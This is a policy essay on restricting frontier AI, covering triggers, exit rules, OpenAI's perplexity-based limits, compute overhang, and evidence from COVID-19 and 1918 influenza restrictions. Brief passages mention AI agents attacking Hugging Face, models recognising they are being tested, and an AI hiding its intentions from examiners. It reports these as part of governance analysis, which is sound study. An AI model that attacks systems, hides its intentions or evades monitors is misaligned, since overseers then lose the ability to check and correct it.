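| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked new chips; distributed training; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Deceived chip monitoring; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

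Barnett points out that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly and that companies keep publishing better methods for distributed training. He cannot say how much time is left, because nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many or can measure in advance whether a model will be able to automate AI research. He concludes that governments should act early because a warning may come after the point of no return.

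Barnett's proposals would impose a fairly small burden. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology, talk to rival countries and require companies to report their models' capabilities. Those reports could warn of a dangerous model, but none of the proposals would stop anyone from training one or slow the improvement of algorithms, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. His argument therefore makes a strong case for preparing now. Whether to also restrict training or research now depends on how close dangerous models are, and those restrictions would be far more burdensome.

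### A trigger based on the gap between capability and safety

A restriction could also start when capability gets too far ahead of safety work. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether two competing companies would voluntarily slow down for this reason. In their model, AI is safe up to a certain level of capability, and safety work raises that level at a constant rate, more slowly than companies can advance. Once the leading company passes that level, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The risk stays the same or grows as the company gets further past it.

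In the cooperative outcome, the company that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety work covers, then stops until either safety work or its rival catches up. It accepts some danger because a more capable model earns more, but stops when going further would put too much of its future profit at risk. Once the companies are level, both pause as long as they aren't too far ahead of safety work.

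Suppose two equally advanced companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety advances at half the companies' top speed. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 5% a year. If they start level with safety, both are better off slowing down when racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year.

Even so, each company may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the risk is low. When the risk is intermediate, either racing or this kind of restraint can be stable, depending on what each company expects of the other. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable.

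The stopping point would probably be too late for everyone else, because the companies in the model care only about their profits and ignore the harm a disaster would do to others. Safety in the model also advances at the same rate however capable AI systems are, which leaves out Bostrom's main reason for waiting. No existing test measures what level of capability safety work covers.

Restraint becomes harder when companies can hide their internal models, because one can then build a lead before its rival responds. To use the gap as a trigger, a regulator would need regular access to the kind of internal data that METR saw at Anthropic.

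## How should a restriction end?

Most of the 2026 restrictions ended when the company that imposed them decided it had done enough. A longer restriction, or one that binds several companies, needs an exit rule that everyone knows in advance. That rule determines whether supporters have to justify keeping the restriction or opponents have to justify lifting it, and what happens if the first guess about how long the restriction should last is wrong.

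### Four exit rules

A restriction with a fixed end date lapses unless the government extends it, so the burden of proof is on those who want it to continue. Companies can plan around the date. If the date is too early, they resume work that is still dangerous. If it is too late, people needlessly go without useful AI, but only until then.

The government can instead let the restriction renew automatically until somebody lifts it. Anyone who wants to lift it must then make the case for doing so. This protects against underestimating how long the restriction is needed, but an overestimate may never get corrected. Officials have a reason to leave the restriction in place, because they will be blamed for any disaster that follows its removal, while hardly anyone will blame them if it prevents the discovery of a cure.

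Ending a restriction when a safety milestone is met puts the burden on developers, who have to show, for instance, that they can reliably monitor their models. Nobody has to guess how long this will take. But if the milestone is too easy, the restriction ends while AI is still dangerous, and if nobody can meet it, the restriction never ends.

Bostrom's basic model can illustrate the difference between ending a restriction on a set date and ending it at a milestone. Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of catastrophe and safety research lowers that risk at a constant rate $r$.

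| Rate of safety progress, $r$ | Risk left after a fixed five-year pause | Length of a pause that ends when the risk reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.3 years |
| 0.1 | 30% | 23 years |
| 0.01 | 48% | 230 years |

A government that doesn't know $r$ can promise how long a restriction will last or how low the risk will be when it ends, but not both. The milestone in the table is idealised, since regulators have no test that can show the risk has fallen to 5%.

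The fourth rule is a limit that rises as evidence comes in. Developers have to justify each increase, and the regulator can correct a bad guess at the next review, so most mistakes are smaller than under the other rules. But every review gives companies another chance to lobby, and good results from today's models may not carry over to the next ones.

Bostrom similarly argues for basing the decision on evidence. Adding repeated safety tests to his model improved the expected outcome, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. A fixed delay can't be shortened or extended in response to test results. He adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

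### Why a rising limit may be the safest rule

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the fourth rule. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. Scaling up further increases society's gain if the technology is good and society's loss if it is bad. The company knows at least as much as the regulator about whether the technology is good. It is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

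People learn about the technology by scaling it up ("learning by doing"), which may do permanent damage. They also learn as time passes ("learning by waiting"), for instance when a side effect takes years to appear, but waiting postpones the benefits.

An invented example shows how the two compare. Suppose a system that people will use for ten years has an 80% chance of being good. At full scale, it brings 10 units of benefit a year if it is good and does 30 units of harm a year if it is bad. Going to full scale at once has an expected value of 20 units over the ten years. If a year's wait shows whether the system is good, waiting is worth 72 units, because society gives up one year of benefits and avoids all the harm. If only use can show this, a year at one-tenth of full scale is better, with a value of about 67 units.

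Most of this value comes from the option to halt later. A company that is still at a low level when bad news arrives can stop there, but it can't undo going to full scale. Companies may not value this option enough. In the example where waiting reveals the truth, a company that bears less than about 13% of the harm would go to full scale immediately.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. For each period, the regulator sets the limit at the highest level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows by then. The company may do anything up to that limit. The limit can stay where it is if the news is bad, or rise if the news is good.

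The regulator in the model doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants, so it compares policies by their worst possible result. The proof that the cap does best has two parts:

1. The company might know no more than the regulator. In that case, no tax or rule can do better than the regulator choosing the path itself, so no policy can guarantee society more than that.
2. The cap guarantees this much. If the company goes right up to the cap, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the company stays below it, the company has found restraint worthwhile, and since it is keener on risk than society, its restraint is good for society too.

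Other policies can match this guarantee at the start, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that only the adaptive cap is also time-consistent, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. A policy is time-consistent if the government never finds a replacement that does at least as well against every possible company and better against some. The government then has no reason to abandon the policy, so it doesn't need to bind its successors. A fixed end date is not time-consistent, because a government that had promised to lift a restriction in January would want to break its promise if danger signs appeared in December.

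The model also works if researchers can use the time to fix a dangerous technology as well as learn about it. But the proof doesn't show how high the cap should be, which depends on how likely the danger is and how fast evidence arrives. It also assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has gone and can stop it there. The assumption that nobody can scale back fits published model weights better than an AI model on a company's own servers, which the company can switch off.

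Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a good outcome doesn't prove the risk was worth taking. But they are right that people learned by building these systems. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have postponed much of what researchers now know about how capable models misbehave.

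### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until companies agreed on shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On November 22 he proposed a possible standard, under which companies would agree on a first limit for their models and on what they must achieve before going beyond it.

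The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI published scores, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, though he doesn't know what they will be, at scores between 0.7 and 0.68, where that probability would be roughly 50%.

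His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and he expects models to recognise more often that they are being tested.

An advantage of perplexity is that companies can measure it before they know what a model can do, but a common limit would require them to measure it the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total log loss of 910. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.91, the same as GPT-4's. If the other uses 1,300 tokens, its model's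 loss per token is 0.70, and the model appears to be at the edge of Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

Mint's *Explained* lists other weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much stronger system. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in capability, so the later thresholds would have to be closer together.

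On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles. They want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and they want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

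The first principle could still apply after any particular safety problem is solved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, but they do not promise to end it.

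Neither proposal gives a number for the first limit or specifies who would verify that a company may pass it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave no start date. Reuters, cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), observed that he also left open exactly what the milestone is and how to measure it. The proposals put the burden of proof on developers, but without an outside verifier, each developer would decide whether its own proof was good enough.

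### Halts that could last decades

Barnett and Scher (2025) want a much more demanding milestone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they propose a worldwide halt to frontier AI until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades of research. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers human extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon.

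Barnett and Scher would first build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and monitoring technology that would let governments halt AI together. Governments could build it before agreeing on whether to use it. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low under a halt, but they rate the risk of locking in bad values or an oppressive regime as medium. They concede that a halt is not a complete strategy. They don't intend it to last forever, because its purpose is to give a more mature field time to build advanced AI cautiously. But two honest experts could apply their standard for ending it, "justified confidence", very differently.

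*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, would postpone superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. Meanwhile, companies in several countries would keep scaling slowly and publish everything except their model weights. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

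An end date as distant as 2040 has some of the weaknesses of any fixed date. If researchers solved the main safety problems by 2032, people would lose eight years of benefits, and if they hadn't solved them by 2040, governments would have to negotiate an extension. The slow scaling should help, since researchers would have steadily better models to study and governments would get evidence along the way about whether 2040 was a good guess.

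### Overhang

AI progress may be much faster after a restriction than before it. Suppose a government bans training runs larger than today's for two years. Companies keep buying chips to serve customers, and their stock of chips still quadruples every year. When the ban ends, they can do a training run 16 times as large. If training methods have also become three times as efficient each year, that run will be as good as one 144 times as large with the old methods. Without the ban, the same increase would have come in several steps, and people could have tested each new model before the next one arrived.

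The size of the overhang of chips and better methods that builds up during a restriction depends on what the restriction covers. If it bans only large training runs, companies can still use revenue from customers to buy chips, and their researchers can still improve methods. If it also covers research, methods improve more slowly. If it cuts off customers too, companies have less money and less reason to buy chips, so the overhang is smaller, but the restriction costs far more.

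An overhang isn't always dangerous, and in Gan's model the faster progress after a pause can even lower total risk. That faster progress is more dangerous if safety researchers need time with each new model, or if society needs experience with weaker systems to prepare for stronger ones. In either case, a pause can delay dangerous AI by two years and still leave researchers less time to study the systems that come just before it. A pause may also let companies that were behind catch up, so more of them reach the dangerous level at once and none has enough of a lead to slow down for safety.

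Bostrom describes a more extreme case. If hardware and algorithms improve for long enough during a pause, people may be able to run dangerous models on ordinary consumer devices, and no government could then control them.

One remedy is to lift the limit gradually. After the two-year ban above, the government could let the largest permitted run double every three months. Since the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, companies would have to wait another two years before they could use all their chips. Training runs would still grow 16-fold a year during that time, compared with four-fold before the ban, and better methods would add to this growth. A gradual exit can therefore last as long as the restriction itself, and it needs just as much enforcement.

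Governments could also limit the stock of chips while the restriction lasts. If companies could at most double their stock over the two years, the largest run could at most double when the ban ended. But customers would also have fewer chips, and a country outside the agreement could keep building. If the chips already existed, governments could agree to destroy some of them, but returning to the original level would mean destroying 15 of every 16. That would waste an enormous investment, and companies would still have the improved methods.

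### The risk that a restriction never ends

Some opponents of a pause worry that it will never end. They argue that if an advanced AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, developers might be unable to prove it safe, and a rule requiring such proof could block AI for decades. Each year of waiting also increases the jump in capabilities expected from overhang when the restriction ends, which gives governments a reason to extend it again. People who fear for their jobs or prefer the world as it is may also want to keep the restriction.

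A long restriction also needs ever stronger enforcement. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If governments made computation ten times as expensive, the price would return to its old level in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would make dangerous models affordable even sooner. Any country that broke the agreement could become very rich, and governments have failed to stop tax havens even though the gains from those are much smaller. Critics conclude that a pause of several decades would probably require something like a world government with intrusive surveillance, which might outlast the pause.

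Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. A brief moratorium might turn into a "de facto permaban", or governments might keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. The controls needed to enforce it could also push the world towards totalitarianism.

Most of the other dangers on his list could arise while the pause was in force. Badly designed rules could slow useful products and crowd out real safety work with paperwork. An exemption for national security could move AI from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight. Research might continue in secret or in less careful countries, and states might come into conflict over accusations of cheating. A recession could make people more hostile to one another. The world would also stay exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

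Bostrom warns that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do harm. If nobody paused and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to warnings about AI. The campaign could also convince governments that AI is worth racing for, push some activists towards violence or lead AI companies to sideline their safety researchers. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, and he accepts that calls for a pause could also do good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research as a milder alternative.

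Supporters of a pause reply that few of them want to ban AI forever. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Supporters also argue that a restriction need not cover all AI. Research could continue, and governments could permit systems as experts came to understand them, just as a ban on testing nuclear weapons leaves room for nuclear power. On this view, a permanent ban on systems that nobody can show to be safe is reasonable as long as safe ones remain legal.

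Other supporters want something much milder. Dean Ball, who signed a letter in favour of pacing AI, is quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that he and most of the signatories he knows have a temporary slowdown in mind. They would even accept progress much faster than today's. The worry about a permanent ban hardly applies to this version, though another commentator quoted there admits to having no idea how to measure the speed limit.

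Supporters also doubt that a pause would lead to a police state, because voters and governments would give up the pause before accepting that much surveillance. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for a halt of several decades. If they are right, the pause might collapse over the surveillance it needs before researchers had reached MIRI's standard, and the overhang would by then be very large.

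The strongest reply is that a society can still lift a restriction it has kept for too long, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. When the risk of extinction is high, this favours keeping a restriction too long over ending it too soon, but only if the society can still change its mind. A government could protect that ability by requiring a public vote every year or two to renew the restriction, and by publishing in advance what evidence would lead it to raise the limit. The votes would put part of the burden of proof back on those who want to continue the restriction. A failed vote could also end the restriction too early, so a government that feared a sudden jump could have a failed vote start a gradual release instead of ending the restriction at once.

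## What do epidemic restrictions show about strength, timing and length?

Nobody has restricted AI for long enough to learn which exit rule works, but governments have far more experience of restricting daily life during epidemics. In early 2020, almost every country tried to slow COVID-19 by closing schools, banning gatherings or ordering people to stay at home. Public-health experts call these measures non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) because they work without drugs or vaccines. Countries chose different NPIs and started them at different points in the outbreak, so researchers could compare the results.

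### Why a week matters

The reproduction number, $R$, is the average number of people that one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when $R$ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. For COVID-19, estimates of $R$ before anyone was immune or taking precautions ranged from about 2 to 3.5. NPIs lower $R$ by reducing contact between people. $R$ also falls as more people recover and become immune.

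In *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control*, Morgan, Woolhouse and colleagues (2021) assume an initial $R$ of 2.8 for the UK, with infections doubling every three days. At that rate, a week's delay means about five times as many infections ($2^{7/3}$), and two weeks' delay means about 25 times as many. Reversing that growth takes much longer. In the simplest epidemic model, infections grow or shrink at a rate proportional to $R-1$, so a lockdown that brings $R$ down to 0.7 takes six weeks to undo one week of growth ($7\times1.8/0.3=42$ days). At an $R$ of 0.9 it takes 18 weeks, and at 0.5 less than four. A government that starts late must therefore be stricter or keep its measures for longer to reach the same level of infections.

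The UK announced its first lockdown on March 23, 2020. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an official public investigation, concluded that the government had acted too late. It cited modelling in which locking down one week earlier reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. It also thought the lockdown might have been shorter, or unnecessary, if milder restrictions had come sooner.

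A fivefold difference in infections would suggest about 80% fewer deaths rather than 48%. The 48% figure makes sense if infections were no longer doubling every three days by mid-March. People had begun to avoid each other, and the government introduced several milder measures between March 12 and March 21. Both figures are model estimates of what an earlier lockdown would have done.

### The best plan and the safer plan

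Suppose a government can keep up a restriction for only four weeks. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, worked out when it should start and how strict it should be. Their model divides the population into people who can still catch the disease ($S$), people who are infectious ($I$) and people who have recovered:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-b\beta SI,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=b\beta SI-\gamma I.$$

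Here $\beta$ is the normal rate of contact that spreads the disease, $b$ is the share of that contact the restriction still allows, and $\gamma$ is the recovery rate. The example uses an initial $R$ of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days. The aim is to minimize the peak share of people infectious at once, because hospitals come under most strain at the peak.

Without restrictions, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak. The best four-week plan lowers this to less than 15%. It first allows just enough contact to keep $R$ at 1, so the number of infectious people stays level while more of the population becomes immune. It then stops all contact for the rest of the four weeks. A fixed level of strictness does almost as well if the government chooses the right level and start date.

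How strict a restriction should be depends on how long the government can keep it in place. A government with more time should start earlier and use milder restrictions. If it has very little time, it should stop all contact for as long as the restriction lasts.

All of these plans depend on precise timing. The table gives the peaks calculated from the model's equations for a four-week stop to all contact.

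| When the four-week stop begins | Largest share infectious at one time |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| At the best moment | 16% |
| A week too early | 23% |
| A week too late | 26% |

The best time to start epidemic restrictions is while infections are rising quickly, because people who have already recovered can't be infected in a second wave. Starting a week earlier loses half of the benefit, and starting a week later loses two-thirds. Few governments would dare to wait until infections are rising quickly, and those that tried could easily get the timing wrong.

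Starting a restriction late is worse than starting it early, because the peak has already happened by the time a late restriction begins. If the restriction starts early, the highest peak comes after it ends. By then the government knows more about the disease, may have more hospital beds, and can impose another restriction.

Morris and colleagues recommend combining a short, strict measure with a mild one that lasts throughout the epidemic. By the same equations, a constant 25% reduction in contact alone keeps the peak to about 20%, which is lower than with a total stop that starts a week early or late. The mild measure lasts for months, so the two burdens aren't equal. But the mild measure slows the rise in infections, so starting the strict one a few days early or late does less damage.

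Morgan and colleagues reached similar conclusions after comparing five patterns of restriction, including an immediate lockdown, a gradual one and one that switches on and off. They assumed that milder measures had already cut transmission by 30%. In their main comparison, tightening for 12 weeks and then relaxing for another 12 worked best, reducing the peak from 14.6% of the population to 7.6% and the share ever infected from 79% to 49%.

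The best start date was again easy to miss. For most of the shapes, it was safer for a restriction to be too strict than too lenient, and too long than too short. A well-timed second restriction could make up for a first one that started too early, but not for one that started too late.

When the team sent its first briefings to British government advisers in February and March 2020, it assumed an initial $R$ of 2. By the summer it had raised this to 2.8. In the basic model, that change alone raises the share of the population infected at the peak of an unrestricted epidemic from 15% to 28%, so a plan designed precisely for the first estimate would have been badly wrong.

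The models assume everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so they can't compare a general lockdown with one for older people only. They also don't count the harm restrictions cause. The finding that it is safer to keep restrictions too long than to lift them too soon is therefore only about infections, and a government also has to consider closed schools and lost jobs.

### Rebound

Infections can rise again when a restriction ends, because people who avoided the disease can still catch it. If a country with very few cases stops all contact for four weeks, the number of infectious people in the model above falls to about 14% of its starting level. Once contact resumes, the number returns to that starting level in two weeks. The epidemic is therefore delayed by six weeks, and its peak is almost the same.

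Extending such a restriction may not help. Morgan and colleagues simulated an immediate lockdown that cut transmission by another 60%. A longer lockdown delayed the later peak but barely reduced it, because few people became immune in the meantime.

The delay can still be extremely valuable if people use it to develop something better than a lockdown, such as a vaccine. Morgan and colleagues find that a government aiming to hold out until then should impose restrictions early, make them strict and keep them in place until the replacement is ready.

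The best short restriction also allows some rebound. Morris and colleagues prove that under this plan infections reach the same peak twice, once during the restriction and once afterwards. If there is no second wave because enough people are already immune, starting the same restriction earlier would have lowered the peak. A government could therefore misjudge its policy if it looks only at whether cases rise again.

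A government can also adjust its restrictions as data come in instead of fixing their length in advance. In *A control framework to optimize public health policies* (2021), Pataro, Oliveira and colleagues designed an algorithm to do this for the Brazilian state of Bahia. Each week it recalculates how strict the rules should be from forecasts of cases, deaths and demand for hospital beds. They fitted the forecasts to data up to August 22, 2020, and found them reliable for up to 25 days ahead. Over the long run, the algorithm tended to produce intermittent restrictions.

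Pataro and colleagues tested this only in simulations. Under the state's real policies, stricter rules didn't always keep people at home. The state's index of official restrictions rose from 41 in April to 49 over much of the summer, while its index of how much people had cut their movements fell from 46% to between 41% and 42%.

### The American cities of 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 is the best-known real example of early action and rebound. American cities had no effective vaccine and chose their own restrictions. Richard Hatchett and two colleagues compared 17 cities in a 2007 study. Cities that introduced several measures early had peak weekly death rates about half as high as cities that did not. The difference in total deaths was smaller, about 20%, and could have been due to chance.

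Philadelphia waited about two weeks after its first reported civilian cases to impose restrictions, and allowed a large parade in the meantime. St. Louis acted within two days. Weekly deaths peaked at 257 per 100,000 people in Philadelphia and 31 per 100,000 in St. Louis.

Howard Markel and colleagues studied 43 cities during the influenza pandemic from September 8, 1918, to February 22, 1919, which *The influenza of 1918* describes as covering the second and third waves. Every city used at least one of three measures: closing schools, banning public gatherings, and isolating the sick or quarantining their contacts. Acting earlier was strongly linked to a later peak (a correlation of 0.74). Cities that acted earlier or kept their measures for longer also had fewer total deaths, but these links were much weaker (just under 0.4).

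Most cities kept their measures for only about two to eight weeks, according to *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*. Cities that relaxed early had second waves. Cities with a severe first wave tended to have a milder second one, partly because fewer people could still catch the disease. These patterns fit the models, in which a short restriction changes the height of the peak more reliably than the total number of infections.

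Comparisons between cities in the 1918–19 influenza pandemic don't prove that the measures stopped the virus from spreading. Influenza left people vulnerable to bacterial pneumonia, and *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* suggests that isolation may have saved lives mainly by keeping patients away from the bacteria. The virus had probably spread too fast in large cities for the measures to do much against influenza itself. The virus also reached the cities at different times, which could affect both how early they acted relative to their outbreaks and how many people died.

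### How strict was a country?

To compare countries during COVID-19, researchers needed a measure of strictness. Most used the Stringency Index from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which covered more than 180 countries. Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, explains how it works. The index is the average of nine scores, each from 0 to 100:

- school closures
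- workplace closures
- cancelled public events
- limits on gatherings
- public transport closures
- stay-at-home rules
- limits on movement within the country
- controls on international travel
- public information campaigns

Each score counts for a ninth of the total, so a full information campaign adds as much to the index as closing every school. Two countries with the same total may therefore have very different policies. The index also leaves out some important policies that the Oxford team recorded separately, including rules on face coverings, testing and contact tracing.

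The index's main limitation is that it measures only official rules, not how well police enforced them or whether people followed them. It also leaves out precautions people took without any rule, so a country could score low while its residents stayed at home out of fear.

Countries didn't base the strictness of their rules on infections alone. Across 173 countries from January 2020 to October 2021, Redlin found a correlation of only 0.15 between the index and reported new cases. Richer countries tended to have milder rules but introduced them more quickly. This complicates comparisons between countries, because a country's wealth and institutions may affect both its rules and its death rate.

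### Which measures slowed COVID-19?

*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) compared 41 countries between January 22 and May 30, 2020. It used daily cases and deaths to estimate how many people caught the virus each day, and from that how $R$ changed. It then looked for the combination of the measures' effects that best explained $R$ across all the countries and dates. This was possible because countries introduced the measures in different orders.

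Haug et al. (2020) examined 6,068 measures in 79 countries and other territories in March and April 2020. They used four statistical methods and scored each type of measure from 0 to 100% based on how it ranked across them. The two studies agreed on many points.

| Measure | Reduction in $R$, with 95% range (Brauner and colleagues) | Score (Haug and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people; cancelling small gatherings | 42% (17 to 60%) | 83% |
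| Closing schools and universities | 38% (16 to 54%) | 73% |
| Closing most non-essential businesses | 27% (−3 to 49%) | Partly included in small gatherings |
| Stay-at-home order or national lockdown, on top of other measures | 13% (−5 to 31%) | 25% |

Together, the measures that Brauner and colleagues studied reduced $R$ by 77%, with a range of 67 to 85%. They reran the analysis under 206 sets of assumptions and data, and the extra effect of a stay-at-home order was small (less than 17.5%) in 96% of these runs.

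A small reduction in $R$ can still shorten a restriction a great deal. The average $R$ without any measures was 3.3. Multiplying the middle estimates in the table gives an $R$ of 0.87 with the first three measures and 0.75 when a stay-at-home order is added. With the infectious period that Morgan and colleagues assumed, infections would take about 13 weeks to fall by four-fifths without the order and about seven weeks with it. A government might reasonably prefer seven very strict weeks to 13 less strict ones. However, the order might not shorten the restriction, because the range for its estimated effect includes no effect.

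Haug and colleagues likewise say that national lockdowns scored low because they usually came after a country had already closed schools and banned gatherings, which left little for a lockdown to add. They say an early lockdown could still have a large effect, but they think a smaller package of measures can often replace it. School closures, bans on small gatherings and airport restrictions worked better the earlier a country introduced them. Information campaigns also did well and cost far less than closing businesses.

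The exact rankings deserve less trust than the broad pattern. *COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention portfolio effectiveness and risk communication predominance* used the same data as Haug and colleagues, and a similar model, but ranked the measures differently. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, a study of 20 countries, ranked bans on large gatherings highest. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University pointed out in NCRC's *Ranking the effectiveness of worldwide COVID-19 government interventions* that the four methods Haug and colleagues used rely on similar assumptions. The agreement between those methods is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

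### Did the strictest rules add anything?

In *On the effectiveness of COVID-19 restrictions and lockdowns*, Spiliopoulos (2022) asked at what point stricter rules stopped helping. He used data from 132 countries between February 15, 2020, and April 14, 2021, a period that covers several waves. His model has four linked equations, for cases, deaths, people's movements and government policy. It accounts for governments tightening their rules when cases rise, which would otherwise make strict rules look harmful.

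He found no further reduction in the growth of cases above a Stringency Index of 51–60, or in the growth of deaths above 41–50. An index of 31–40 achieved about 90% of the maximum effect. Countries in that range typically capped gatherings at between 100 and 1,000 people and quarantined arrivals from high-risk places, but only recommended closing schools and workplaces. At the height of the first wave in April 2020, the median country had an index of 84.

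If this is right, most governments could have had nearly the same benefit at far less cost. Spiliopoulos thinks people took mild rules as a sign of danger and voluntarily became more careful. He acknowledges that strict rules might have worked better if they had been better enforced.

He may be crediting mild rules with a fall in growth that would have happened anyway, because he measures growth as the daily percentage change in the total number of cases so far. This percentage tends to fall as the total gets larger, even if the number of new cases per day is rising. For example, 100 new cases added to 1,000 past ones is 10% growth, while 1,000 added to 100,000 is only 1%. Most countries had no rules during their first few cases, when the percentage tends to be highest.

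His model also implies that cases grow slightly faster when people move around less outside their homes, which he attributes to infections within households. But other research that Redlin cites found that less movement lowered the reproduction number. The general finding that each additional rule achieves less is much better supported, since Brauner and Haug both reached it using different methods. The exact point at which the benefit stops is less certain.

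Spiliopoulos also found that governments were slower to loosen rules than to tighten them. At the same rate of epidemic growth, they had stricter rules when growth had been slowing than when it had been speeding up. This could be sensible caution about a rebound, or reluctance to take the blame for one.

### The dispute over lockdowns

The strongest case against lockdowns comes from three economists, Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke. They combined the results of earlier studies on deaths in the first wave, and concluded in January 2022 that lockdowns in Europe and the United States had reduced COVID-19 deaths by only 0.2% on average. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* reports that a later version of their analysis put the reduction at 2.0 to 3.2%, and at up to 10.7% for particular measures. It describes the evidence as contested.

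Critics objected to the choice of studies. Herby and his colleagues left out studies that simulate an epidemic without a lockdown, which are standard in epidemiology and tend to find large effects. In one of the excluded studies, Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated that restrictions in 11 European countries had reduced $R$ by 82%. Critics also objected to the weighting. The first version gave more weight to studies with statistically more precise estimates, and a single study received most of the weight in the main result.

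Herby and his colleagues replied that simulations build in much of what they are supposed to test. If a model leaves out the precautions people take on their own, the whole fall in infections will appear to come from government orders. They wanted studies that compared real places that had stricter rules with those that had looser ones. Their revised estimate was higher than the first but still small.

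The two sides were partly measuring different things. Herby and his colleagues counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown and asked how much compulsion added to advice alone. Flaxman's figure is the total fall in transmission under a set of measures, including any fall from changes people might have made anyway. So lockdowns could have added little to what people were already doing, even though reducing contact saved many lives. An average across countries also mixes early lockdowns with late ones, which achieve little in Morris and colleagues' model.

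Estimates for the stay-at-home order alone vary just as widely. Haug and colleagues mention one earlier study that estimated lockdowns reduced $R$ by 5% and another that estimated 80%. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* found no association between stay-at-home orders and deaths in 130 countries, but it cites a study of US states that found about 50% fewer deaths with the orders. It also cites an estimate that Denmark would have had 167% more deaths without its stay-at-home measures.

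These disagreements are hard to settle because nobody assigned lockdowns at random. Governments often introduced several measures within days of each other, and acted when cases were rising and people were already frightened. Most countries also introduced them in a similar order. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe in 2020* warns that later measures, such as stay-at-home orders, may look weak only because earlier ones had already removed most of the contact that rules could prevent.

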